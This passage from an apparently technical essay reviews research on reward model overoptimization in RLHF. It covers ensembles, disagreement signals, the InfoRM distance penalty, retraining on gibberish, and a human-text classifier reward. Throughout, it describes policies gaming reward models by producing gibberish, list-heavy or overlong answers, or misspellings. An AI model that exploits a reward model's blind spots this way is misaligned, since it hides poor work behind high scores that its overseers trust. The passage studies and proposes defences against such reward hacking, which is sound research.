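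Coste and colleagues used an ensemble of five 44-million-parameter reward models and a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among labelers. Without a KL penalty, both cautious methods reduced overoptimization under PPO, and adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. In this setting, an ensemble could replace most but not all of the KL penalty.

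Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed more as a policy trained on one of them moved away from its starting point. Reward models with separate pretraining disagreed most and made the best ensembles. The best of a set of sampled summaries, as chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining, beat a summary from the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

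But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five flaws that the ensembles didn't prevent, because their members all rewarded them. About half of a chatbot's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. They cite earlier evidence that ensembles' uncertainty estimates are good near the boundary between good and bad examples but overconfident far from the training data, and gibberish is about as far from that data as text can be. On the other hand, all five flaws appeared in readable text, and the weaknesses that Bukharin and colleagues found were mostly specific to one reward model. Reward models may therefore be less likely to share errors about gibberish than to share a mistaken preference for lists, though the search Bukharin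 and colleagues used favored weaknesses specific to one model.

Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement predicts quality. On ordinary answers from the starting chatbot, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement explained less than 1% of the variation in quality. On texts their search found, the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement explained about half of the variation. They conclude that a constant penalty for disagreement would mostly add noise to training, but that very high disagreement is a useful warning. However, the search was rewarded for driving the two scores apart, so the warning may be weaker for text that drifts in ordinary training.

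### Distance from ordinary answers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* penalizes unfamiliar text with a single reward model. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses its features to keep only what predicts people's choices. During reinforcement learning, the policy earns

r(x, y) − γ √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

where s holds the compressed features of the answer, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of those features over answers written before reinforcement learning. An answer loses most when it is unusual in a respect in which ordinary answers hardly vary. The formula closely resembles the cautious score that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao derived for a simple reward model, and the paper proves that the penalty amounts to a similar kind of caution. It differs from a KL penalty in that improbable wording costs nothing if the features stay normal.

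With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as judge, this penalty did better than a KL penalty with the same reward model. It won 57% of comparisons and lost 13% on prompts that test helpfulness, but won only 30% and lost 24% on prompts that test harmlessness. Developers can also use the distance to decide when to stop training. If the features of ordinary answers follow a bell curve, developers can flag any answer that is further out than 99% of ordinary answers would be, and stop when the share of flagged answers rises.

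GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as reward hacking, by looking for common patterns such as repetition, excessive caution, and copying a good style without any content. Gibberish would probably be an outlier too, but the compression makes this uncertain. If the answers people compared were all fluent, fluency did little to predict their choices, and InfoRM may have discarded the features that separate gibberish from prose. Skipping the compression doesn't solve this, because the paper reports that hacked answers don't stand out in the same way in a standard reward model.

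### Gibberish as training data

None of these experiments tested a repaired reward model on whole pages of gibberish like the Czech string. The closest evidence comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who found gibberish inside long answers using a reward model they didn't retrain, and from Tamber and colleagues, who used heavily edited answers. Developers could easily set up a direct test by marking high-scoring gibberish as worse than ordinary answers, retraining the reward model and repeating the search. If the new search found only text that resembled language, missing data would look like the main cause. If it found new gibberish just as easily, the cause would more likely be learned rewards themselves.

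Random gibberish would add almost nothing to such training, because a reward model learns very little from a pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The Llama-based model that Zhang, Huo and colleagues tested already scored GPT-5's answers about 21 points above random tokens, so training would give such a pair less than a billionth of the weight of a pair with one of their optimized strings. A reward model can learn much only from gibberish that it wrongly scores highly, so developers would have to search for such text rather than generate it at random.

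### A reward for resembling human text

A developer could add a second reward from a classifier that tells human text from machine text, instead of repairing the preference model. Ziegler and colleagues mention two earlier projects that learned a measure of coherence from existing text and used it as a reward, one for summaries and one for longer passages. DeepSeek-R1's developers stopped it from mixing languages with a far cruder rule, which rewarded the share of words in the right language.

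In theory, a perfect classifier would add exactly what the KL penalty lacks. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a person would write answer y. If the classifier sees equal numbers of answers from people and from the reference model, the best possible log odds that an answer is human are log( P(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ). Multiply this by β, add it to the reward along with the usual KL penalty, and the reference model cancels out:

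β log( P / ρ ) − β log( π / ρ ) = −β log( π / P )

The policy is then penalized for drifting from human language instead of from the reference model. This penalty would matter most when the reference model already has an odd style, which an ordinary KL penalty preserves. It also doesn't require knowing P, because the classifier learns the ratio from samples.

A real classifier, like a reward model, would have to extrapolate when scoring gibberish, because its training data contain only text by people and text by a fluent model. Developers could keep adding the policy's latest answers to the machine-written examples during training. This needs no labelers, but it changes the reward while the policy is learning to maximize it. The classifier might also rely on superficial differences. If people make typing errors and the reference model doesn't, a policy could raise its score by misspelling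 words, much as the overoptimized summaries filled up with "pls".
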